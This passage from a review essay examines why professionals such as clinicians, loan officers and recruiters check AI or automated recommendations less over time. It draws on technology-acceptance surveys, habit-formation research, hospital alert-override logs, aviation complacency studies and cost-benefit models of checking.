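Researchers have used UTAUT and UTAUT2 to survey thousands of health professionals about AI, mostly to find out why they do or don't want to use it. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Dingel, Kleine and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 17 studies. Trust had the strongest correlation with intention (.73), followed by performance expectancy, social influence and facilitating conditions (all .66). The meta-analysis included predictors from outside the original UTAUT if at least three independent samples had measured them. Attitude, trust, perceived risk, anxiety and innovativeness met this criterion. Habit did not, which suggests that very few of the studies had measured it.

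Some researchers who used UTAUT2 left habit out. Choudhury (2022), in *Factors influencing clinicians' willingness to use an AI-based clinical decision support system*, surveyed clinicians in Wisconsin about an AI calculator that recommends how much blood to transfuse, using questions from UTAUT2 about expectations, risk and intention. Because clinicians accepted only about 49% of the calculator's recommendations, Choudhury set out to understand their intention to use the calculator "or accept" what it recommended. But a clinician can intend to consult the calculator for every patient and still reject half of its recommendations.

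In many hospitals, AI was too new for a habit to have formed. In *Attitudes, Perceptions, and Factors Influencing the Adoption of AI in Health Care*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the use variable from their model because 81% of the Chinese physicians and nurses they surveyed had never used medical AI. In *Acceptance of artificial intelligence clinical assistant decision support system*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explained 76% of the variation in intention to use an AI system for preventing blood clots, but 55% of their respondents had not used the system.

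The pharmacists in *Beyond willingness* (2026) had much more experience. Xie, Song and colleagues found that 31% of them used an AI support system daily and only 5% had never used one. Intention predicted self-reported use with a weight of .68, about twice the figure from Hong Kong. The researchers did not measure habit, so some of that weight may reflect habit, as it did in Hong Kong.

One survey of physicians did include habit and found practically no effect (a weight of .05, not statistically significant). In *Physician-Patient Communication and Physicians’ Acceptance of a Tailored Digital Health Information Service*, Memenga and Link (2026) asked German physicians whether they intended to offer patients a web-based information service. We can learn little about AI review from this result because the service was not an AI system and only 15% of the physicians had ever offered anything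 like it. The habit questions were also about using digital technologies in general, while the outcome was the intention to offer this one service, a mismatch that violates the principle of compatibility.

*AI in medical education* describes a UTAUT2 survey of medical students that included habit as one of ten factors, again with intention as the outcome. In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Based Precision Mental Health Technologies Among Psychology Trainees*, a 2026 survey, the researchers merged the UTAUT2 questions into two broad scores, neither of which included habit.

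| Study | Sample | Habit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dingel and colleagues | 17 studies of health care practitioners | Not among the predictors | Mainly intention |
| Choudhury | 119 clinicians, US | Not measured | Intention |
| Dai and colleagues | 991 physicians and 1,714 nurses, China | Not measured | Intention |
| Wang and colleagues | 186 clinicians and 324 nurses, China | Not measured | Intention |
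| Xie and colleagues | 338 hospital pharmacists, China | Not measured | Intention and self-reported use |
| Memenga and Link | 364 physicians, Germany | .05, not significant | Intention (service without AI) |

None of these studies had checking as an outcome, but interviews come closer to examining it. Yang, Cheng and Kuo (2025), in *Qualitative study on physicians’ acceptance of a clinical decision support system*, used UTAUT to interview 17 kidney specialists at a Taiwanese hospital. Their system recommended doses of anaemia drugs by fixed rules, without AI. All 17 intended to keep using it, so intention could not explain differences in how they used it. They estimated that they adopted between five and nine of every ten recommendations, and some admitted that when busy they occasionally adopted one without re-evaluating the patient. One explained that the system had already looked at the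 previous dose changes, "so I do not have to figure it out myself". The interviewer was a senior colleague in the same department, which may have made the doctors reluctant to admit how often this happened.

Surveys of bankers, auditors, lawyers and judges need the same scrutiny. Even if habit predicted how often loan officers consult a credit model, we would not know whether they read the bank statements. Similarly, knowing that an auditor intends to use a tool that flags unusual transactions, or that a judge intends to use one that summarises case files, does not tell us whether they would check its output.

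### When the employer requires the tool

Many reviewers cannot choose whether to use the AI system. For example, a bank may send every application through a credit model, or a hospital's software may flag a scan before the radiologist opens it. Reviewers in these settings all use the tool about equally often, so there is almost no variation in use for a model like UTAUT2 to explain.

Suppose radiologists are free to choose whether to use an AI tool, and the number of scans they use it on each week has a standard deviation of 10. With the Hong Kong weight of .24 for habit, a radiologist whose habit is one standard deviation stronger would use the tool on 2.4 more scans a week. If the hospital makes the tool compulsory and the standard deviation of use falls to half a scan, the same difference in habit would correspond to about 0.12 more scans a week. The share of the tool's flags that radiologists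 accept without examining the images could still be anywhere from none to all.

Putting voluntariness back into the model would not solve this. Venkatesh and colleagues note that dropping it affected only the relationship between social influence and intention. In the original UTAUT, voluntariness changed only how much other people's opinions affected someone's plans to use a technology, not how carefully they used it.

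Reviewers who must use a tool can still choose whether to read or ignore its recommendation, and whether to accept or override it. Researchers could study these choices instead of use, but they would need new questions to measure both the predictor and the outcome, and little of UTAUT2 would remain apart from the idea that habit matters.

### How frequent use could lead to unchecked acceptance

There is still a good argument that habitual use affects checking. Habits form through repetition in a stable context, so if habit leads people to use an AI tool more often, it also gives them more opportunities to form a habit of accepting its output without checking. There is some evidence that habit increases use. *Instrumental music teachers’ perceptions and acceptance of Al integration in teaching* (2026) reports that habit was the strongest influence on AI tool use among surveyed teachers in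 Chinese higher education.

The number of times a reviewer accepts a recommendation unchecked is the number of recommendations they see multiplied by the share they accept unchecked. A reviewer who sees 40 recommendations a day and accepts one in ten unchecked will accept 80 unchecked in 20 working days. A reviewer who sees one a week and accepts every one unchecked will accept about four in the same period. The first reviewer is much more careful but has had 20 times as much practice at accepting recommendations unchecked.

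However, the frequent user has also practised checking 720 times. Frequent use gives people practice at whatever they already do, so it could make a careful reviewer's checking automatic as easily as a careless reviewer's acceptance. On this reasoning, heavy use should widen the differences between reviewers, and would lower checking overall only if something favoured acceptance.

Accepting an AI recommendation may become automatic sooner than checking it, because accepting is simpler. *Some habits are more work than others* compares how strongly people habitually start simple and complex behaviours. Among behaviours that people had already established, the average score was 3.53 for simple ones and 2.61 for complex ones. Established complex behaviours even scored slightly lower than simple behaviours that people had not yet established (2.75). Clicking "accept" is very simple, while checking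 can mean opening a chart, finding the right blood test and comparing it with the recommendation.

Several of the younger kidney specialists, however, told Yang and colleagues that as they got to know the system and gained clinical experience, they relied on it less and adjusted doses by their own judgment. They were also learning their profession at the time, so reviewers who are already experienced when an AI tool is introduced may not come to rely on it less.

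Researchers could test the argument by following reviewers from their first week with a tool, logging how many recommendations each one sees and how often each one opens the record, and giving them both the UTAUT2 habit scale and the reworded statements. If the argument is right, checking should decline fastest among reviewers who see the most recommendations. But a count of recommendations might then predict the decline as well as the UTAUT2 habit scale does, and the scale would be worth using only if it predicted the decline better than the count.

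## How a repeated response to a screen becomes automatic

A count of past recommendations can predict a reviewer's behaviour only if repetition changes how the reviewer responds. Psychologists can explain in fair detail how this happens, although much of their evidence comes from everyday behaviour and from animals. The closest evidence from professional work is from hospitals, where computer systems have logged how doctors respond to millions of automatic alerts.

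### From a reason to a cue

A habit's cue can be a place, another person or the action that came just before, as Wood and Neal explain in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* (2007). Any of these becomes a cue by being present nearly every time the person makes the response.

Suppose a loan officer starts using a new credit model that shows its score in a green or red box. At first the officer reads the score, opens the bank statements and then clicks "approve". For two weeks the statements support every green score. Then one afternoon the officer approves a few green applications without opening the statements, reasoning that the model has been right so far and the queue is long.

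The green box is a stable cue because it always appears in the same place after the same click. Wood and Neal describe a study of students who moved to a new university. The students' habits, such as reading the newspaper, broke down when the move changed the setting where they did them, and changes in their goals did not explain the breakdown.

Each click also brings a quick reward, because the screen clears and the queue gets shorter. In an experiment that Wood and Neal describe, monkeys learned to press a lever for juice when a light came on. At first, activity in dopamine-rich brain areas rose just after the juice arrived, but after several days of training it rose when the light came on. A cue may therefore acquire some of the motivating effect of the reward that followed it. Wood and Neal also consider a simpler explanation, that the cue and the response become linked in memory because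 they keep occurring together, and they think both processes may contribute.

If rewards do matter, their timing favours the loan officer's shortcut. The shortcut clears the screen at once, while the benefit of opening the bank statements is avoiding a bad loan, which the officer may never hear about. None of these studies tested whether a cleared screen works as a reward, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

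With enough repetition, a response no longer depends on the original reason for it. Rats that have just learned to press a bar for food soon stop if the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with a toxin, but rats with much more practice keep pressing for a while. A loan officer with a comparable habit would keep approving applications with green scores for a while after learning that the model misreads a new kind of payslip.

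This has been harder to show in people. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, more practice did not make participants less sensitive to what their responses would earn them, but it did make the responses feel more automatic. This feeling was related to how often participants responded out of habit when they should not have. The researchers suggest that a measurable effect may take weeks or months of repetition, which few laboratory experiments allow.

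Psychologists also disagree about whether a goal is still involved. Some think the cue activates a goal, which then leads to the action, much like the stored-intention route in UTAUT2. Wood and Neal favour a direct link, like the automatic route. They cite an experiment in which people learned to predict the weather from patterns on cards. One group learned by trial and error while counting tones, which encourages habit learning, and the other studied the cards with the answers. The researchers then prompted some people in each group to think about achievement. The prompt improved predictions in the group that had studied the answers but worsened them in the trial-and-error group. If a goal had been driving the trial-and-error group's responses, strengthening it should have helped.

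People can still override a habit, but they need self-control and must notice in time. In diary studies of everyday mistakes, up to 40% of slips were habits that replaced what the person meant to do, such as driving to work when they had set out for the shops. A loan officer could likewise mean to open the next applicant's bank statements but click "approve" out of habit before noticing.

### How long a habit takes to form

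Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers to choose a new eating, drinking or exercise behaviour and do it once a day for 84 days, always after the same daily event. One example was drinking a bottle of water with lunch. The volunteers also rated how automatic the behaviour felt, on a scale from 0 to 42. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's ratings:

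y = *a* − *b*e^(−*cx*)

Here *y* is automaticity on day *x*, *a* is the level at which it stops rising, *b* is the distance from the starting level to *a*, and *c* is the speed of the rise. On this curve, each repetition adds less automaticity than the one before.

The curve fitted well for 39 of the 82 people who provided enough data. Their median time to reach 95% of their final level was 66 days, but times ranged from 18 to 254 days, and the longest were projected beyond the end of the study. The often-quoted figure of 66 days therefore comes from fewer than half of the participants, who had been unusually consistent. After a single missed day, automaticity fell by an average of only 0.29 points and recovered when the person resumed.

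These volunteers had one opportunity a day, while a reviewer may see dozens of recommendations. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023) found that going to the gym typically took months to become a habit, while handwashing in hospitals took only weeks. According to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, the researchers had records of more than 30,000 gymgoers and more than 3,000 hospital workers, and a radio-tag system had tracked the workers' handwashing over nearly 100 shifts. Clicking "accept" is more like handwashing because it is brief and happens many times in a shift, so a busy reviewer seems more likely to form the habit in weeks than in months.

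*Time to Form a Habit*, a systematic review, reports that people form stronger habits when they choose the behaviour themselves. Reviewers rarely choose their software, so their habits may be weaker. *Habits, Quick and Easy* found that a stable setting mattered less for handwashing when people thought of the task as simple. If the same is true of clicking, the habit might survive some changes to the screen.

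### Habit and habituation

Repetition can also weaken a response. Habituation is a decline in someone's reaction to a recurring stimulus. The standard definition, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, excludes declines caused by tired muscles or by sense organs adapting.

Habituation is the loss of a response, as when a pharmacist who used to stop at every red warning now hardly notices them. A pharmacist whose hand moves to "dismiss" whenever a warning appears has acquired a new response, which is a habit.

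*Learning in Plants* lists the signs of habituation that researchers look for in any organism. Habituation develops faster when the stimulus is weak or frequent, and it spreads to similar stimuli. The lost response returns after a long break or a strong, unfamiliar event, although people can habituate to that event too.

A pharmacist who had habituated to red warnings should therefore notice them again after a few weeks of leave. A habit of clicking "dismiss" would probably last through the leave, since habits are slow to change. A pharmacist may have both, and an employer who sees only how quickly the warnings are dismissed could not tell whether habituation or habit was the cause.

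### Calculating habit strength from a log

Surveys ask people how automatic their behaviour feels. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, instead calculated the strength of physicians' habits from a log of how they had responded to earlier alerts. They used this formula:

H(t+1) = H(t) + α(a(t) − H(t))

H(t) is how strong a physician's habit of dismissing alerts is when alert number t appears. It runs from 0 (no habit) to 1 (the strongest possible habit). The response, a(t), is 1 if the physician dismisses the alert and 0 if they act on it. The learning rate, α, determines how far one response moves H.

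Suppose α is 0.05 and a physician starts with no habit, so H is 0. The first dismissal raises H to 0.05. The second closes 5% of the remaining gap of 0.95, so H becomes 0.0975. After n dismissals in a row, H is 1 − 0.95^n, which is about 0.64 after 20 alerts and 0.95 after 60. If the physician acts on the next alert, H falls by 5% of its value, to about 0.91. It then takes 14 more dismissals to bring H back to 0.95.

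Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with three learning rates. The choice makes a large difference to how quickly H grows:

| α | H after 20 dismissals | H after 60 dismissals | H after one exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

H rises along the same kind of curve that Lally and colleagues fitted to their volunteers' ratings. At their median speed (*c* = 0.042), a volunteer's rating closed about 4% of the remaining gap each day, close to the 5% per alert in the worked example. However, a missed day lowered ratings by less than 1% of the scale, so the lowest learning rate may describe exceptions better.

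### The catheter alerts

The log came from a hospital campus in Singapore. In March 2017 the campus introduced an alert about patients whose urinary catheter had been in place for a long time, because catheters can cause infections. The alert appeared whenever a physician opened such a patient's record. The physician could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or click "dismiss". No physician had seen the alert before, so Wang and colleagues set every physician's H to 0 at the start.

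By December 2018, 1,152 physicians had received 66,049 alerts about 1,874 patients and dismissed 91.2% of the alerts. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13.2% in under one second, which is too little time to read the text. The average response time was 5.90 seconds for a physician's first alert and 2.43 seconds for the 60th.

Part of that fall in response time may have come from a change in which physicians were responding. The average physician received about 57 alerts, so many never reached a 60th, and those who did may have been faster from the start. Wang and colleagues also compared each physician only with themselves. Response times were still shorter when H was higher, but the evidence was weaker (p < .10).

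Physicians with a higher H were more likely to dismiss the next alert, at every learning rate and at every rank from intern to specialist. The analysis accounted for circumstances including how many alerts the physician had already received, the patient's length of stay, and whether the alert appeared during a ward round.

Wang and colleagues report that the odds of dismissal increased "by 0.642 to 0.810 times" for each standard deviation of H. Taken literally, this means the odds were 64% to 81% higher. When H is scaled from 0 to 1, the separate estimates for each rank are 3.24 for interns, 2.60 for residents, 1.59 for fellows and 1.83 for specialists. Wang and colleagues label these odds ratios, but the confidence intervals are symmetric, which is typical of the logarithms of odds ratios. If the main figures are logarithms too, each standard deviation of H multiplies the odds by about 1.9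 to 2.2. The association is positive either way, but its size is uncertain.

### Why a physician might keep dismissing the same alert

H is a weighted average of a physician's past responses, in which recent ones count most. With α at 0.05 and a long record, the last 20 responses carry 64% of the weight. Saying that H predicts dismissal is therefore close to saying that physicians who dismissed many recent alerts tend to dismiss the next one. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced H with a simple rate of past dismissals.

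As with mobile internet use in Hong Kong, the cause may be a lasting circumstance rather than a habit. A physician may have concluded that the alert is useless, or may work on a ward where the nurses manage the catheters.

A rising H does not show that a physician's behaviour has changed, either. If a physician dismissed 91% of alerts at random from the first day to the last, H would start at 0 and rise to about 0.58 after 20 alerts and 0.87 after 60, only because the average takes time to approach the physician's actual dismissal rate. H would not help to predict which alerts this physician would dismiss next. The association that Wang and colleagues found, however, suggests that a physician's dismissals tended to come in runs.

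The alert's design would also have produced runs of dismissals. An alert stopped appearing once a physician acted on it, but a dismissed alert came back the next time the physician opened the record. Suppose a physician opens one patient's record ten times while waiting for a urologist's opinion, dismisses the alert nine times, and acts on the tenth by giving a reason for keeping the catheter. The recorded dismissal rate is 90%, although the physician dealt with the catheter as soon as the opinion arrived. Physicians in the study acted on 5,813 alerts, about three per patient on average, so the 91.2% dismissal rate doesn't mean that they neglected nine out of ten catheters.

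Quick dismissals could also be sensible, because the alert gave the same clinical guideline every time, and a physician who had read it that morning would learn nothing new from it in the afternoon. But an AI recommendation changes from case to case. A radiologist who accepts a new finding in under one second can't have examined the scan in that second, though they may have examined it before the finding appeared.

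Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with a growing habit, but the results would probably look much the same if physicians had good reasons to keep dismissing the alert. Wang and colleagues do not claim that habit caused the dismissals. They note that separating habit from other causes would require studying physicians' intentions, which is difficult in a working hospital.

### Other studies of ignored alerts

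In *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, Baysari, Tariq and colleagues (2017) proposed that when doctors receive too many alerts, overriding them becomes a habit, triggered by cues in their surroundings and involving little conscious intention. They objected to hospitals' long-standing practice of treating the share of alerts that doctors override as a sign of how useful the alerts are, because it assumes that doctors read each alert and judge it irrelevant. According to Wang and colleagues, the proposal drew on observations of physicians at work and interviews with them.

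In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. One was overload, where clinicians get too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, a gradual loss of response to the same alert, which is close to habituation. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received.

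Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and less likely to accept when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. These results support the explanation that uninformative alerts overloaded clinicians. If desensitisation were the cause, acceptance of new reminders should have started high and fallen over time. Only one of six new reminders, for flu vaccination, followed this pattern, and its acceptance probably fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

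This is evidence against clinicians forming a separate habit for each new reminder, but weaker evidence against a general habit of closing reminders. These clinics had used the same records system since 2003, so many clinicians may have learned to close its reminders years before the new ones arrived. Their acceptance of a new reminder would then be low from the first day and could not fall much further.

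Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 51.9% among those who first accepted it. As in Singapore, habit could explain this, but so could a good reason that still applied. For example, a patient who refused a vaccine once may well refuse it again.

Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, followed 993 doctors in Seoul through 2.7 million medication alerts over 18 months. On average, the doctors' override rates were 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The researchers suggest that the doctors had become familiar with the system and tired of it.

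This is weak evidence for a habit of dismissing. The alerts appeared as lines of text under the prescription, and a doctor could override one by carrying on with the order, so there was no "dismiss" button to click out of habit. If the doctors had been forming a habit along the curve that Lally and colleagues found, overrides should also have risen fastest at the beginning, but the upward trend began around month 12. Habituation seems a better fit, though it too usually develops fastest at first. A change in patients or prescriptions could also have played a part.

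For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One said of alerts that "you just click through them automatically", and another compared them to whack-a-mole. Some had broken the pattern after making a mistake or changing roles, but expected it to return. One said that after a long time without a mistake, "your brain kind of becomes complacent again". This fits Wood and Neal's account of slow learning, in which a few exceptions hardly weaken an established habit.

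Other answers fit habituation. One doctor said the colour of an alert makes no difference once it has popped up 20 times in a day. Doctors also learned to dismiss alerts by watching colleagues do it, so a new doctor may start dismissing them before much practice.

Many of the doctors saw their quick dismissals as efficient. They recognised an alert from its title or layout, knew what it was about and moved on. Often they did not feel fatigued by it. Newton and colleagues conclude that response times and override rates are not enough to identify alert fatigue. These measures are not enough to identify habit either, because a doctor who recognises an alert and one who clicks without thinking may both take two seconds.

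### When clearing the screen means accepting

The physicians in these studies learned to dismiss the machine's advice, while the concern with AI review is that people will learn to accept it. If the studies do show a habit, it is one of clearing the screen in the quickest way available, and whether this leads to acceptance depends on how the software works. The last two rows of this table are invented examples:

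| System | Quickest way to continue | What happens to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter alert in Singapore | Click "dismiss" | Rejected |
| Medication alert in Seoul | Carry on with the order | Rejected |
| Credit model that requires a written reason to depart from its score | Click "agree" | Accepted |
| Radiology report that already contains the AI finding | Sign the report | Accepted |

A doctor could have the same habit with all four systems but reject nearly all the advice from the first two and accept nearly all of it from the other two. The data-labelling experiment described earlier supports part of this, because people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work. But that shows an effect of effort, which can influence someone's first response, before any habit exists.

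The advice also differs in quality. Doctors considered many of the alerts irrelevant, so they rarely lost anything by dismissing them. If an AI system is usually right, accepting its advice clears the screen and usually gives a good result too. Newton and colleagues suggest that busy clinicians might automatically accept more accurate AI alerts instead of rejecting them, although the doctors they interviewed had apparently used only conventional, rule-based alerts.

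But if accepting and overriding each take one click, reviewers can clear the screen just as easily by overriding. If they still accept nearly everything without checking, something besides a habit of clearing the screen must be responsible, such as their trust in the system.

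## How automation complacency reduces checking

Reviewers who trust a system may stop looking for its mistakes. Human-factors researchers call this automation complacency and have often studied it in aviation, where pilots spend long flights watching equipment that rarely fails. Complacency doesn't require a well-practised response such as clicking "accept", so it could explain why people check less even when a system is new to them.

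### What counts as complacency

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, use a working definition of complacency with the usual three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Others must be able to observe the worse performance, which is usually a system failure that the person missed.

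Suppose a radiologist stops examining scans that an AI tool has cleared. If the tool makes no mistakes that month, the radiologist misses nothing, so he or she is not yet complacent by this definition. This makes complacency hard to detect in a hospital or a bank, where errors are rare and may take years to be discovered. In a simulator, researchers can make the automation fail on purpose and see who notices.

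The definition does not specify why the person monitors too little. Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019) notes that the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from American pilots and others, defines complacency as a kind of "self-satisfaction". Parasuraman and Manzey give a less judgmental explanation, that the person's attention has gone to something else.

### Attention and competing tasks

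People with several tasks have to divide their attention, and they can give less of it to a task that a machine seems to be handling. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency therefore occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A loan officer with a ringing phone and a customer at the desk has less attention left to check a score that is nearly always right.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993. Participants did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The system sometimes failed to deal with a fault, and participants were supposed to notice and step in.

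Participants detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when its reliability kept changing. In a further test, where monitoring the gauges was their only task, they detected nearly every failure even though reliability was constant. They were clearly able to see the failures, so the low detection rate probably came from attending to the other tasks.

An AI tool that is equally accurate every week resembles the constant-reliability condition. But a radiologist with no other work would probably miss more than a few errors, because reading a head scan is much harder than reading a gauge.

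Competing tasks also seem to reduce monitoring. Gawron describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992 in which failure to monitor was the major problem. The most common reason for it was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation. In Gawron's example, the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami, the crew were busy with a landing-gear light while the plane lost height.

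Another experiment that Gawron reviews fits this explanation less well. Forty students did a similar set of three tasks after filling in a questionnaire about their potential for complacency. High scorers were worse at monitoring the automation, but they were also worse at tracking, which they did by hand. If they had moved their attention from the automation to the manual tasks, their tracking should not have suffered. They also tended to be more prone to boredom, so perhaps they paid less attention to everything.

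Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argue that they overlap and that attention is central to both. A loan officer who accepts a model's wrong refusal without opening the bank statements shows complacency by monitoring the model too little, and automation bias by using its recommendation instead of looking for evidence. Attention might also explain why some students in the prescribing experiment opened the drug reference but still obeyed a false alert.

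Parasuraman and Manzey found automation complacency and automation bias among experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. A senior radiologist therefore can't rely on experience alone to guard against either.

### Learned carelessness

Competing tasks explain why a busy reviewer skips a check, but reviewers may also check less from month to month while their workload stays the same. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute this to a feedback loop called learned carelessness.

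A loan officer checks a model's score against three months of bank statements and finds it correct. The officer trusts the model a little more and opens only one statement for the next applicant. The model is right again, so one statement seems to have been enough. Soon the officer stops opening statements, and nothing bad happens.

The officer is learning from misleading evidence. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, skipping a check does no harm 98 times out of 100. Checking less also hides errors. If a check catches 60% of errors, an officer who checks all of 1,000 recommendations will find about 12 of the 20 errors, while one who checks a random tenth will find about one. The second officer could easily conclude that the model is wrong once in a thousand cases, when it is wrong 20 times.

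The same thing can happen without automation. *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes a 2015 near miss involving track workers near Doncaster in England. The team had walked back from a job safely while trains were running, and after lunch they assumed they could safely do it again. They all agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part. The earlier walk was weak evidence of safety, because even a dangerous walk usually ends without an accident.

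### When it makes sense not to check

Checking takes time, and a reviewer who checks a very accurate system less often may be making a sensible choice. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should call people complacent only if those people monitor less than is optimal. Even someone who monitors optimally will miss some failures. Aerossurance quotes their warning that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real fault may be poor design.

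A simple calculation gives the optimal amount for a single recommendation. Checking is worth it when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

Here *p* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *L* is the loss if a wrong recommendation is accepted, *c* is the probability that a check catches the error, and *k* is the cost of checking.

Suppose a wrong lending decision costs $5,000, a check catches 60% of errors, and the officer's time for one check costs $15. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of $60 (0.02 × $5,000 × 0.6), which is more than the check costs. If the model is wrong 0.2% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of only $6, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is 0.5%, or one wrong recommendation in 200.

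At the lower error rate, 1,000 recommendations contain about two errors, which together cost $10,000. Checking all of them would cost $15,000 and prevent about $6,000 of that loss. An officer who checks none will miss both errors. An investigator who looks only at those two files might well call the officer complacent, but would be wrong on Moray and Inagaki's view.

However, some cases can be worth checking even when the average error rate is low. If the model is wrong 5% of the time on an unfamiliar kind of payslip, checking one of those applications prevents an average loss of $150. The officer also needs to do some checks to know the error rate. An officer who has stopped checking won't notice if it rises from 0.2% to 2%.

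The result also depends on whose losses we count. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, while the loan officer loses nothing. A patient suffers from a missed haemorrhage, and a client may lose a case because of a false citation, although the lawyer could also face a fine. If the reviewer bears only a share *s* of the loss, the reviewer's own gain from a check is *s* × *p* × *L* × *c*:

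| Error rate | Reviewer's share of the loss | Total gain from a $15 check | Reviewer's own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | $60 | $60 |
| 2% | 10% | $60 | $6 |
| 0.2% | 100% | $6 | $6 |
| 0.2% | 10% | $6 | $0.60 |

If the tool is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer bears 10% of the loss, the check is worth doing overall but not for a reviewer who spends $15 of their own time on it. They would have to bear at least a quarter of the loss for the check to be worth their time. A reviewer may therefore check the optimal amount for themselves but far too little for the patient or borrower. Professionals have a duty to the people they serve, so it seems right to count the whole loss when setting the standard for checking. If a missed haemorrhage does harm equivalent to $500,000, a check that catches 60% of errors is worth $600 even when the tool is wrong only 0.2% of the time.

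*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated how often people in a flight simulation should have looked at each task, and compared this optimum with data from an earlier experiment. Unlike in the loan example, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than the optimum, as complacent people would. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The researchers concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

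### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people weigh the benefit of checking against the effort it takes, they should put in less effort as AI improves. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) presents a model in which this drop in effort makes decisions worse. In the model, a recruiter can accept the AI's judgment of a candidate or make the effort to find out the right answer.

Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and the effort needed to guarantee one reduces that value to 0.9. If the AI's judgment is 85% likely to be right, accepting it is worth 0.85 on average, so the recruiter makes the effort and decides correctly. If the AI's judgment is 95% likely to be right, accepting it is worth 0.95 on average, so the recruiter accepts it and is wrong one time in 20. The better AI leads to less accurate decisions but leaves the recruiter better off. Judged by the recruiter's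 own interests, this is not complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense, though an employer who pays for bad hires may disagree.

Dell'Acqua then tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter an AI that was always right, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

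Recruiters with the 85% AI followed its recommendations more often than those with the 75% AI, and spent less time on each application. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent even more time than those with no AI, so the weaker tool seems to have made people work harder. They also decided more accurately than recruiters with the 85% AI, but the difference was statistically significant only on a score that accounted for their confidence, not on a plain count of right and wrong decisions. The HBS AI Institute's summary of the study, *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, leaves out this qualification.

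Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the approximate accuracy of each group from Dell'Acqua's estimates:

| AI support | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation from the better AI. Using their own judgment lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. They may have made less effort, but their bigger problem was rejecting too many good recommendations. Dell'Acqua's model leaves out this problem because Dell'Acqua assumes, for simplicity, that effort always leads to the right answer.

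The loan calculation also leaves out the chance that a check leads a reviewer to reject a correct recommendation. Suppose this happens in 1% of the cases where the model is right, and each such mistake also costs $5,000. With a 2% error rate, these mistakes cost an average of $49 per check (0.98 × 0.01 × $5,000). The average gain per check falls from $60 to $11, which is less than the $15 cost of checking. Reviewers who often reject correct recommendations might do better to check less often or to improve how they check.

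Collins also points out that the two groups read slightly different descriptions of their AI. One said the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other said it had performed "well" and made "some". We therefore can't tell whether recruiters responded to the accuracy figures, this wording or the AI's actual performance during practice. Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the difference in accuracy, but is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort. So the study is stronger evidence that people put in less effort with a better AI than that they make worse decisions.

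### Weak accountability and intentional neglect

Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, define AI complacency as employees' tendency to "intentionally neglect" validating AI output, even when it contains errors. They trace it to weak accountability, meaning that employees don't expect to have to justify how they checked the output.

Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 online participants, who imagined themselves in various service jobs. In one experiment they worked for a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two were wrong. One described the shop as open 24 hours a day, and the other offered free shipping on all orders instead of only those over $50. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that basic verification was enough and that the posts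 could go straight to the client.

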